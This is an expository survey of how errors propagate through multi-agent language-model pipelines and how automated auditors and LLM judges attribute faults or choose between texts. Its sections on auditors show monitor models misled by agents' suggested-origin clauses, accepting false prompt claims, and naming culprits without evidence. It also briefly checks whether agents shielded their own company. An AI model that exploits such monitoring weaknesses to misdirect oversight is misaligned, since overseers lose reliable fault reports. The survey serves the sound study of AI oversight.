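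If the Boeing figure went through this system, the model would give the following chances.

| Stage | Form of the error | Chance that the next check misses it | Chance that every check so far has missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $71.2 billion | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Analyst | 8.3% increase | 48.3% | 11.9% |
| Writer | cost headwinds | 89.3% | 10.6% |
| Reviewer | approved report | no further check | 10.6% |

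In the experiment, 16.2% of the planted errors survived to the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference from 10.6% to numbers that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

A more basic problem is that multiplying the three probabilities requires 48.3% to be the chance of escape for errors that had already escaped the first check, and the published results suggest it is not. The first check caught about 261 errors and all three together caught 266, so the second and third caught only about 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed. By the model's probabilities, they should have caught about 48. The three checks used the same method, so they probably missed the same kinds of errors. The final survival rate was as low as 16.2% partly because agents also drop figures as they rewrite. Even with no checks, 39% of the errors disappeared.

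Singh and Pawar recommend placing the first check between the researcher and the analyst, and the second between the analyst and the writer. They consider the third not worthwhile when resources are limited. The counts support putting the first check early, when a program can compare $71.2 billion directly with the filing, but give less reason to add a second check of the same kind.

The comparison with a single check at the end is less convincing. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with an end check and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. But the end check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. A system that sent a flagged report back for correction might do much better. In a separate experiment, a program with access to reference values detected 91.9% of the errors after the researcher's stage and still detected 67.1% after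 the reviewer's. GPT-4o, judging the text without reference values, detected 72.0% after the researcher's stage and 50.9% after the reviewer's.

In 87 of the 266 cases that the early checks caught, however, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report.

### Five stages that are each right 95% of the time

A simple way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. If five stages are each right 95% of the time, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This assumes that the stages' errors are independent, so that a mistake at one stage doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next.

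Suppose instead that the first stage is right 95% of the time and the other four copy its answer. Each stage is still right 95% of the time, but now all five are wrong together the other 5% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Four stages copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage is right | 95% | 95% |
| All five are right | 77% | 95% |
| All five are wrong | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |

With independent errors, agreement among five stages would be strong evidence. With copying, it is worth no more than the first stage's answer.

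Most real stages do something in between. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can pass on an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of answers that arrive right, *h* the share of those that the stage spoils (its harm rate), and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The share that leaves right is then

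a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

If the first stage is right 95% of the time, and each later stage spoils 5% of the right answers it receives and repairs no wrong ones, the fifth stage is right 77% of the time. If each later stage also repairs half the wrong answers it receives, the fifth stage is right 91% of the time.

For the stages to be independent, each would need a repair rate of 95%, meaning it would have to be right 95% of the time even when its input was wrong. The reviewer in the Boeing example cannot come close to this because, by the data-processing inequality, it cannot recover information about the filing that its input has lost. A more capable model in the same position would have the same limit.

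An agent may adopt an earlier agent's error even when it has enough evidence to answer correctly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models questions along with enough evidence to answer them, then compared their answers with and without a message from another model. The receiving models answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with it. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and test. Of the 82 changed answers they examined, 77 matched the wrong answer in the message.

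The experiments also ruled out some simple explanations. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference, and neither did letting the model answer before it saw the message. In many cases the model cited the correct evidence and still gave the other model's answer. Giving a stage evidence is therefore not enough on its own to make its errors independent.

### What went wrong in 3,211 failed debates

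Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified communication failures on a larger scale in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Their corpus covers finance, medicine, ethics, coding and questions that require several facts. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

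One debate could have several labels, so the counts overlap.

| Failure | Debates | Share of the 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or tool result misread | 14 | 0.4% |
| Evidence or tool result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |
| Other information poorly shared | 29 | 0.9% |
| Correction ignored | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agents agreed too early | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Wrong framing kept after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |

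Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each debate, suggested descriptions of what had gone wrong and sorted them into categories. GPT-4.1-mini helped add and split categories, and the researchers removed redundant ones by hand.

To check the automatic labels, three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the detailed categories. They then labeled the debates using the categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the automatic labels scored 0.84 against the labels the annotators agreed on for detailed categories and 0.91 for broad ones.

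This is good support for the common labels but almost none for the rare ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about one debate with the "misread" label, too few to check the count of 14. The category is also narrow, since Pitre and colleagues counted misunderstood questions separately, in 351 debates.

Automatic labels can be wrong when agents discuss each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a model that treated an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error.

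Failing to correct mistakes may matter more than making them. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates, and reasoning errors were about equally common in successful and failed debates. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

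Misreadings may be rare but slow to surface. In failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed, a misread observation typically took 8.5 steps to produce a visible failure, compared with 5 steps for a fabricated fact, though there were only 10 misreadings. In one of the systems, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the error that the agents never used.

### Structured handoffs, repair and harm

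A structured handoff replaces free text with a message in a fixed form. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested structured handoffs on chains of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and works through the question, and a critic reviews the result. All three see the original question, so a later agent can solve it again, unlike the reviewer of the Boeing report.

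Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on exam questions (AGIEval), programming (PythonIO) and logic (LogiQA). In the simple version, each agent passed its answer to the next. In the structured version, the system validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and kept a record.

The structured version was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons, less accurate in 5 and equal in 2. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6% for three Claude agents on PythonIO, and from 57.4% to 77.2% for three GPT-4o agents on AGIEval. The gains on LogiQA were smaller, at most about 7 points.

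The handoff cannot explain all of this. Claude scored 53.5% on PythonIO when working alone, but as the planner in structured chains it was right 96.1% of the time, before any handoff. The new prompts or answer format may account for most of that gain.

The repair and harm rates show more clearly what the later agents did. Barrak reports them as shares of all the answers an agent handled, which makes repairs look rare because most answers arrived correct. Barrak also describes them as totals for all three tests, but every percentage matches a whole number of AGIEval answers, which suggests they cover only that test. The rates and the final accuracies can be used together to calculate how each critic treated the wrong and right answers it received.

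| Critic | Repaired, as share of all answers | Spoiled, as share of all answers | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.20% | 0.89% | 41 of 134 (31%) | 7 of 655 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.04% | 1.90% | 16 of 68 (24%) | 10 of 458 (2.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.66% | 0.25% | 21 of 85 (25%) | 2 of 704 (0.3%) |

All three critics repaired more answers than they spoiled, but they left more than two-thirds of the wrong ones uncorrected. A critic's usefulness also depends on how many answers are already right. At these rates, Claude would lower accuracy if more than about 92% of the answers it received were already right, and Gemini would do so above about 99%. These limits assume that the rates stay the same on easier questions, which Barrak did not test.

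In *LaunderBench*, Jiao and colleagues attached GPT-4o's own label for the sourcing to its summary. The label preserved a judgement that the prose had lost, and the number of weak claims presented as established fell from 76 to 3. In a related test, a fixed English sentence worked as well as a machine-readable field, so the benefit came from passing the judgement on unaltered, not from the format.

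The same mechanism also passes on wrong judgements. When Jiao and colleagues had a weaker model produce the labels, it misclassified 41 of the 100 weakly sourced claims as independently supported. Across four answering models, the claim was presented as established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct label. A structured handoff therefore makes it more important to check the agent that fills in the label.

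### Tasks on which a chain helps

Chains help most when a later agent receives something it needs and could not easily produce itself. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, messages helped models much more when they had no evidence of their own. When they did, the average effect was close to zero (−0.6 points) because the help and the harm nearly cancelled out.

A message can be useful even if its final answer is wrong. On one test that required combining several facts, Gong and colleagues looked at 69 questions that the sending model, Kimi K2.6, got wrong and the receiving model could not answer alone. Kimi's messages still raised the receiving model's accuracy by 19 points. In most of the improved cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiving model picked it out.

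Results on exam questions provide some support for repeated attempts. A GPT-4o planner correctly answered 59.5% of AGIEval questions, and adding two more GPT-4o agents raised this to 77.2%. Adding the same two agents did not change accuracy on PythonIO or LogiQA, which stayed at 89.0% and 71.4%, respectively.

New evidence seems to help more than additional agents. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, giving agents access to source texts cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests whose questions required several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven had no significant effect.

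*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states that dividing a sequential task among agents helps only if a handoff brings new observations or new capabilities. It cites a planning task in which every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) likewise found that arrangements of several agents amplified errors by factors of 4.4 to 17.2 relative to a single agent. Not all of these arrangements were chains, but the results are evidence against splitting up a task that one model can already do.

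A strong single model is often the fairest comparison. Gemini alone scored 92.4% on AGIEval, and three Gemini agents with structured handoffs scored 93.5%. Barrak found that structured chains typically cost two to three times as much as a single model and took longer. The extra cost and time may be worthwhile for a financial report, but a reviewer with access to the filing would probably help more than another agent that sees only the text.

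## An automated auditor that reads other agents' reports

In the Boeing example, the first of four agents produced the wrong figure, and the last one approved it. If a reader later notices the mistake, somebody has to work out which agent introduced it. A developer can do this by reading the log, but logs are long, so researchers have been testing whether a language model can do it instead, a task they call *automated failure attribution*. The model acts as an auditor that reads other agents' traces or reports and identifies the agent or step at fault.

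If one developer runs all the agents, the auditor can have the whole log. If the agents belong to different companies, the auditor may get only each agent's report on its own step, which may include the agent's opinion about where a fault came from. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how such opinions affect an auditor. When none of the agents had suspected the step where the fault began, the auditor almost never identified it from their reports, although the same model usually identified it from the original documents.

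### Finding the faulty step in a full log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the standard version of the task. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the auditor has to name the earliest. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements.

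GPT-4o, the main model tested, was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once, succeeding in 53.5% of cases. On the shorter logs, however, this method found the right step only about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. The model's best overall result for finding the right step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected.

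Newer models do better. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Who&When, and GLM-5.3-Flash on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. Their method, also called CoLFA, starts from the final answer and follows handoffs and recurring numbers or names back to the steps that contributed to it. It then shows the auditor those steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest.

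| Logs | Auditor | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log at once | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash, whole log at once | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The Who&When rows are not strictly comparable because Luo and colleagues gave the auditor the correct answer to each task, while Zhang and colleagues averaged results from tests with and without it.

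*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between identifying the faulty agent and identifying the faulty step. On the longer Who&When logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of cases but the right step in only 35.7%, though these percentages are consistent with a test set of just 28 logs. The study also found that small models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. For Qwen 7B on the shorter logs, a simple classifier using this activity found the right step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same dataset, which may explain part of its advantage.

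Missing context also makes the task harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. They judge that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. They collected 220 failures with both the agents' inputs and outputs recorded. With the full record, an auditor named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% from the outputs alone. Their reported gain of "up to 76%" is the relative increase in step accuracy, a rise of 13 percentage points. Letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy further, to 33%.

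The two datasets also assign blame differently. Suppose the Boeing reviewer had been given the company's filing and told to check every figure against it. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the researcher agent, because a correct figure at that point would have made the report correct. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the report could still have been corrected until the reviewer missed the error. A developer would probably want to know about both mistakes, but an auditor scores zero if it names the one that the dataset doesn't blame.

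Investigators may have to use models despite these error rates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had models do much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, though they found the models often unreliable.

### Six agents and one planted defect

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw materials, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. One agent handled each step and filed a structured report. In each defective case, a program placed a single defect at one of the first five steps, because no later agent could have noticed a defect at the sixth. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required record. Every defective case had an otherwise identical counterpart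 without the defect.

After each step, the program added a fixed completion marker to the shared documents, along with the defect if it belonged there. The agents did not pass their own text to one another, which kept errors from compounding as they did in the financial reports. An agent's opinion could reach the auditor only through its filed report.

The design had 480 base cases. Each ran five times under each of 12 versions of the instructions, both with and without the defect. Every run used six agents, for 345,600 requests in the full design. Arslan ran this design once with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents ("GPT chains") and once with Claude Haiku 4.5 ("Claude chains"). The main auditor was a different model, Qwen3-30B, which had to name the step where the defect had entered. The defects were spread evenly over five steps, so an auditor that always named the same step would be right 20%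 of the time.

The 12 versions of the instructions were designed to test the study's original hypothesis, which Arslan had registered publicly before collecting the main data. Some versions made flagging problems each agent's own duty, and others made it a shared duty. Arslan predicted that the difference in how often agents raised an alarm under these two conditions would grow as the six steps were divided among more companies, and that it would grow more than the difference under matching instructions about documentation.

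The hypothesis failed. The estimated effect was 1.1 percentage points on GPT chains and −1.3 points on Claude chains, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. The findings about the auditor come from other analyses of the same simulation, most of which Arslan had not registered.

### Reports compared with the original documents

On GPT chains, the auditor named the right step in 26.0% of cases when it read the agents' reports and in 63.9% when it read the raw documents. On Claude chains, it did equally well with either, at about 63%.

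The chains differed in how well the agents' alarms indicated the defect's location. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini named step 1 in 95% of its alarms, almost regardless of where the defect was. The mutual information between the step it named and the true step was 0.046 bits out of a possible 2.3, compared with 0.715 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Arslan then separated the cases by whether any agent had named the true origin. On GPT chains, no agent had named it in 5,875 cases, or 59.5% of those in the comparison. The auditor found the true origin in 4.1% of these cases from the reports and in 60.3% from the raw documents. Random guessing among the five steps would have scored 20%, and always naming step 5, the most common origin in this group, would have scored 31%. In about 94% of these cases, the auditor reading the reports chose a step that some agent had wrongly suggested.

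The reports could also be more useful than the documents. When at least one agent in a Claude chain had named the true origin, the auditor identified it in 80.6% of cases using the reports and 69.1% using the documents.

### Deleting one clause

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show which difference matters. Arslan therefore ran a narrower experiment. When an agent raised an alarm, its report gave the type of anomaly, then the clause "Suspected origin: step N", then a free-text description. Arslan deleted only that clause and gave the auditor the same cases again.

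Suppose the freight documents at step 4 list 480 crates, while all the earlier documents list 500. The retail agent notices the mismatch, describes it and adds "Suspected origin: step 1". If that clause is deleted, the auditor still learns about the mismatch but doesn't see the agent's wrong guess.

| Agents | Did any agent name the true origin? | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
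|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

None of the four confidence intervals included zero. The clause was harmful when the agents were wrong and useful when they were right.

On GPT chains, the auditor's overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5% when the clause was removed from the reports. The shortened reports contained nothing that the full ones lacked, so the auditor could have done at least as well with the full reports by ignoring the clause, and it had used them badly. The agents had probably also left out some of the evidence, since the auditor still did worse with the shortened reports than with the raw documents (45.2% against 60.3% when no agent had named the true origin).

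Arslan checked two other explanations for the gain. The free text might have given the answer away, so Arslan excluded every case where the text named the true step or the company responsible. On GPT chains this removed 4 of 5,864 cases and left the gain unchanged. On Claude chains it removed almost a third of the cases, and the gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points. The auditor might also have changed between the two runs, which were two days apart, so Arslan repeated both versions in one shuffled run and got gains of 41.3 and 29.0 points.

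The gain depended heavily on where the defect was. On GPT chains, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 73.5% for defects at step 5 but only from 1.3% to 8.8% for those at step 2. Arslan suggests that the evidence for a late defect is more recent in the record. The auditor may also name late steps more often when it has no suggestion to follow, which would raise its accuracy in this group because late origins are overrepresented. Its 45.2% accuracy is 14 points higher than it would get by always naming step 5, so it probably did trace some defects, but the 41-point gain may overstate how many.

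### When to withhold the agents' conclusions

Whether deleting the clause helps overall depends on how often the agents are wrong. Here "wrong" means that no agent named the true origin, and "correct" means that at least one did. Arslan gives the net change in accuracy as

Δ = P(wrong) · Δ_wrong + P(correct) · Δ_correct

where each P is the share of cases of that kind and each Δ on the right is the change in accuracy in those cases. With the figures for GPT chains:

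- If the agents are wrong in 60% of cases, the net change is 0.60 × 41.2 − 0.40 × 14.7, a gain of 18.8 points.
- If they are wrong in 10% of cases, it is 0.10 × 41.2 − 0.90 × 14.7, a loss of 9.1 points.

The gain and the loss cancel out when the agents are wrong in about 26% of cases, or about 25% for Claude chains. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27%, so deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy on those chains (63.2% with it, 63.5% without).

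On GPT chains, the formula predicts a gain of about 18.6 points, nearly twice the actual 9.5-point rise in overall accuracy. The overall figures apparently include cases outside the two groups, such as those where no agent suspected any step and there was no clause to delete. A company using the formula would have to allow for such cases.

The company would also have to estimate how often its agents are wrong, which it could do by running them on test cases with known defects. The estimate would hold only as long as real cases resembled the test cases. Arslan proposes keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to people who find them useful. Letting the auditor see the conclusions only after it has given a first answer may not be enough, since answering first did not clearly help the models that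 Gong and colleagues tested.

### Silent agents and false alarms

An auditor should also be able to tell when nothing is wrong. Arslan tested this by informing the auditor that a defect might or might not exist and that reporting none could be correct.

| Case | Agents | Cases | Auditor named a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, every agent silent | both models | 7,996 | 0.0% |
| Clean, at least one false alarm | GPT-4.1 Mini | 2,868 | 34.4% |
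| Clean, at least one false alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 281 | 62.6% |
| Defective | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4,000 | 40.5% |
| Defective | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,999 | 40.4% |

On Claude chains, the auditor was more likely to accuse someone after a false alarm than when there was a real defect. Arslan concludes that it relays the agents' accusations more than it checks them. The false alarms support this better than the 7,996 silent cases do, because accusing no one was correct in the silent cases. Defective cases that every agent missed would be a stronger test of whether the auditor can find a fault by itself, but the rates combine them with other defective cases.

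The auditor also tended to accept claims in its instructions. In an earlier run, the instructions included the claim that a defect had been introduced, which was false for clean cases. Even when every agent had been silent, the auditor accepted this claim in 62.3% of clean cases on one set of chains and 83.3% on the other. Arslan draws no conclusions about false accusations from that run because the run measured obedience to the prompt.

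### Stronger auditors and a second setting

Arslan repeated the clause experiment with two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 200 cases for each combination of chain and type of suggestion. Another repetition was set in software delivery, where six vendors handled the steps from receiving source code to releasing the product. The table gives accuracy with and then without the clause for the cases in which no agent had named the true origin.

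| Test | GPT chains | Claude chains |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, Qwen3-30B | 4.1% → 45.2% | 8.7% → 35.4% |
| Supply chain, GPT-5 | 5.0% → 28.1% | 16.0% → 24.5% |
| Supply chain, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.5% → 52.5% | 46.0% → 76.5% |
| Software delivery | 6.8% → 54.5% | 11.5% → 72.6% |

The clause lowered accuracy in every test. Claude Sonnet 5 was affected least, and on Claude chains it found nearly half of the true origins despite the wrong suggestions. On GPT chains, GPT-5 was affected almost as much as Qwen3-30B and recovered less after the clause was removed. A more capable auditor is therefore not necessarily more independent, though newer models might do better.

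The effect of deleting a correct suggestion varied more. With the two stronger auditors, accuracy fell by 30.0 and 17.5 points on GPT chains but by only 4.5 and 1.5 points on Claude chains, where both confidence intervals included zero. In software delivery, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on one set of chains and rose by 4.0 on the other. Arslan says there was no loss there, but the interval for the first figure runs from −13.8 to +9.9, so a loss as large as the 9.0 points on the original Claude chains is still possible.

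### What Arslan planned and what came later

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Shared duty and number of companies | registered hypothesis, not supported |
| Reports compared with raw documents | planned in advance, but with a different kind of report |
| Split by whether an agent named the true origin | exploratory |
| Deleting the clause | exploratory |
| Clean cases and false alarms | exploratory |
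| Stronger auditors, software delivery | planned before their own data, outside the original registration |

Under the registered plan, the auditor would read the messages agents sent each other. Since the agents in the simulation exchanged no messages, Arslan used their filed reports, which included a clause giving the suspected origin. That clause lowered accuracy on GPT chains, so the change of plan may have widened the gap between reports and documents. The clause experiment avoids this problem because it compares reports with reports.

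Exploratory results need more caution, because a researcher who tries many analyses will find some striking differences by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the harm here, because Arslan fixed the procedures for the stronger auditors and for software delivery before collecting those data, and the harm appeared in all six combinations. Its size in other settings is much less certain, since it ranged from 8.5 to 61.1 points.

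All the cases were synthetic, and only two models served as agents. Arslan screened seven other inexpensive models on defective cases. Five raised an alarm at fewer than 5% of steps, and three never raised one in 300 attempts. An auditor of those agents would have had almost no suspicions to follow up. One person checked a sample of the cases and found it debatable whether some of the missing records mattered.

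Companies might also have a motive to blame one another, which the simulation did not give its agents. Arslan checked whether agents protected their own company. Agents were less accurate about defects that had started in their own company, but company boundaries made no difference once Arslan accounted for the agents' position in the chain.

### What an auditor needs to see

A report with the opinions removed may still lack the information needed to identify which component caused a fault. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated 312 runs of an agent system, 216 of them with a fault. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step uses the reference to update that record.

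With the full log, five models detected nearly every failure and identified the step where it began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu cut the log down to the generic fields that two common monitoring standards provide, the models still detected nearly every failure but identified the step where it began in at most 0.5% of cases. Instead, they almost always named the later step that had updated the wrong record.

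Accuracy at finding the origin fell to zero for all five models when only the record of which reference each component had selected was removed. That record shows what a component itself did, while the clause that Arslan deleted, "Suspected origin: step N", gives an agent's opinion about where a defect entered. A report can include the agent's own decisions and leave out its suspicions about others.

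The high scores on the full logs may not carry over to real failures. On 218 of the logs that Chen and colleagues collected, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models could recognise an unanswerable case. They made pairs of runs whose faults began at different steps but whose visible records were identical, so no auditor could tell them apart. They told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often the models still named a single origin when the record was detailed, with and without a further instruction to rule out the alternatives first.

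| Model | Basic instruction | Told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

When the record was sparse, none of the models named an origin. More detail made them more likely to name one, even though it didn't help distinguish the two possible origins. The stricter instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline 34.0% of the cases that did have an answer, up from 24.3%.

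## Language models that choose between human and machine writing

When a language model picks the better of two product descriptions, there is usually no known right answer to check its choice against, unlike in the tests of auditors of agents' reports, where researchers knew where each fault began. People still use models to grade answers, shortlist applicants and recommend purchases, and language models increasingly write the text being judged too. The model that writes is then the producer, and the model that judges is the consumer.

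A language model acting as a judge might favour text by any language model over text by a person, and it might also favour text from its own model over text from other models. Experiments support the first preference much more strongly than the second, although some recent results support both.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description, abstract or plot summary. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own versions and also acted as judges. A judge received the human text and one model's text for the same item and had to recommend one. It received every pair twice, once in each order.

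A judge might prefer the model's text because it is better written. To allow for this, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice without knowing whether a human or a model had written each text.

| Item | Writer | People chose the model's text | Models chose it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
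| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People mostly preferred the human-written product descriptions, while the models mostly preferred the machine-written ones. The evidence on abstracts and films is weaker. The gaps there are small enough that a larger panel of people might change them. The models also wrote their film summaries from only a title and year, so those summaries could differ from the human ones in substance as well as style.

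Yu (2025) suggested in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the judges were responding to style rather than authorship, and that some of the human writing may have been less polished. Yu added that if models learn what communicates well, their preference may reflect efficiency more than prejudice. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They also counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded people's. They accepted that style might be the cause, but thought it a mistake to treat a description's style as evidence about the product.

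The reply is convincing about products. But both descriptions were of the same product, so judges could compare only the writing, and the human judges could say they had no preference. In a real shop, where products differ in price and features, fewer choices would probably depend on the writing style.

### Separating a shared taste from an own-model premium

The experiment also contains evidence on whether a judge favours its own model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results in three tables, one for each type of item, with five writers down the side and the same five models as judges across the top. The diagonal holds each model's verdicts on its own text. A high figure there proves little, because the model may write text that every judge likes, or may favour machine-written text in general. Żatuchin separated these effects with the model

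y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i=j] + e_ij

where

- y_ij is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human text
- μ is the overall level
- a_i is how much all judges like or dislike writer i's text
- b_j is how strongly judge j leans towards model-written text in general
- γ is the own-model premium, which counts only when writer and judge are the same, since [i=j] is then 1 and otherwise 0
- e_ij is whatever remains.

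In an invented example with three models, A, B and C, the overall level is 70%, the writer effects are +10, 0 and −10 points, the judge effects are +5, 0 and −5 points, and the premium is 6 points.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **91%** | 80% | 75% |
| B | 75% | **76%** | 65% |
| C | 65% | 60% | **61%** |

Judge A chooses its own text 91% of the time, which is 21 points above the overall level. Of those points, 15 come from A's general appeal as a writer and leniency as a judge, and 6 are the premium for its own text. Judge C has the same premium, even though it chooses its own text less often than any other writer's, because 70 − 10 − 5 + 6 is 61. Subtracting the average of the other six cells in the table (70%) from the average of the diagonal (76%) gives the premium. Each writer and each judge appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so their effects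 cancel out.

Żatuchin rebuilt the real tables from 21,828 valid choices in the public records of the experiment.

| Items | Average on the diagonal | Average elsewhere | Own-model premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

The pooled premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the premium was at least as large as the one observed, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

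Results varied across pairings of writer and judge about four times as much as random sampling of the choices would explain. An analysis that treats every choice as separate evidence ignores this variation, which makes the same premium look highly significant. Averaging out the differences between pairings would require more models, because more choices from the same pairings would not remove them.

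The design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting 3.4, so it could easily have missed anything much smaller. For films alone, an 80% chance required a premium of 8.5 points. The experiment included only one pair of models from the same company, too few to show whether such models favour each other, and none of the five models was released after 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

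All five judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. This shared preference was far larger than any extra preference a judge showed for its own writing.

### How order changes a result

A judge that always picks the first text will choose the model's text exactly 50% of the time when it sees each pair in both orders, even if it prefers one kind of writing. Laurito and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a judge picks the first text 80% of the time and the model's text in 90% of the remaining cases. It then chooses the model's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from a judge with no preference, although the judge strongly favors the model's text when it doesn't choose by position.

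Żatuchin could measure the effect of order in 27 runs where the records included position. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than the other judges did, but order decided 72% of the items when Llama judged these descriptions, compared with 26% for the other judges. Among items where the choice stayed the same in both orders, Llama favoured its own text slightly more than the others did, by 1.9 points. The effect of order can also vary between runs. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time and then 49%.

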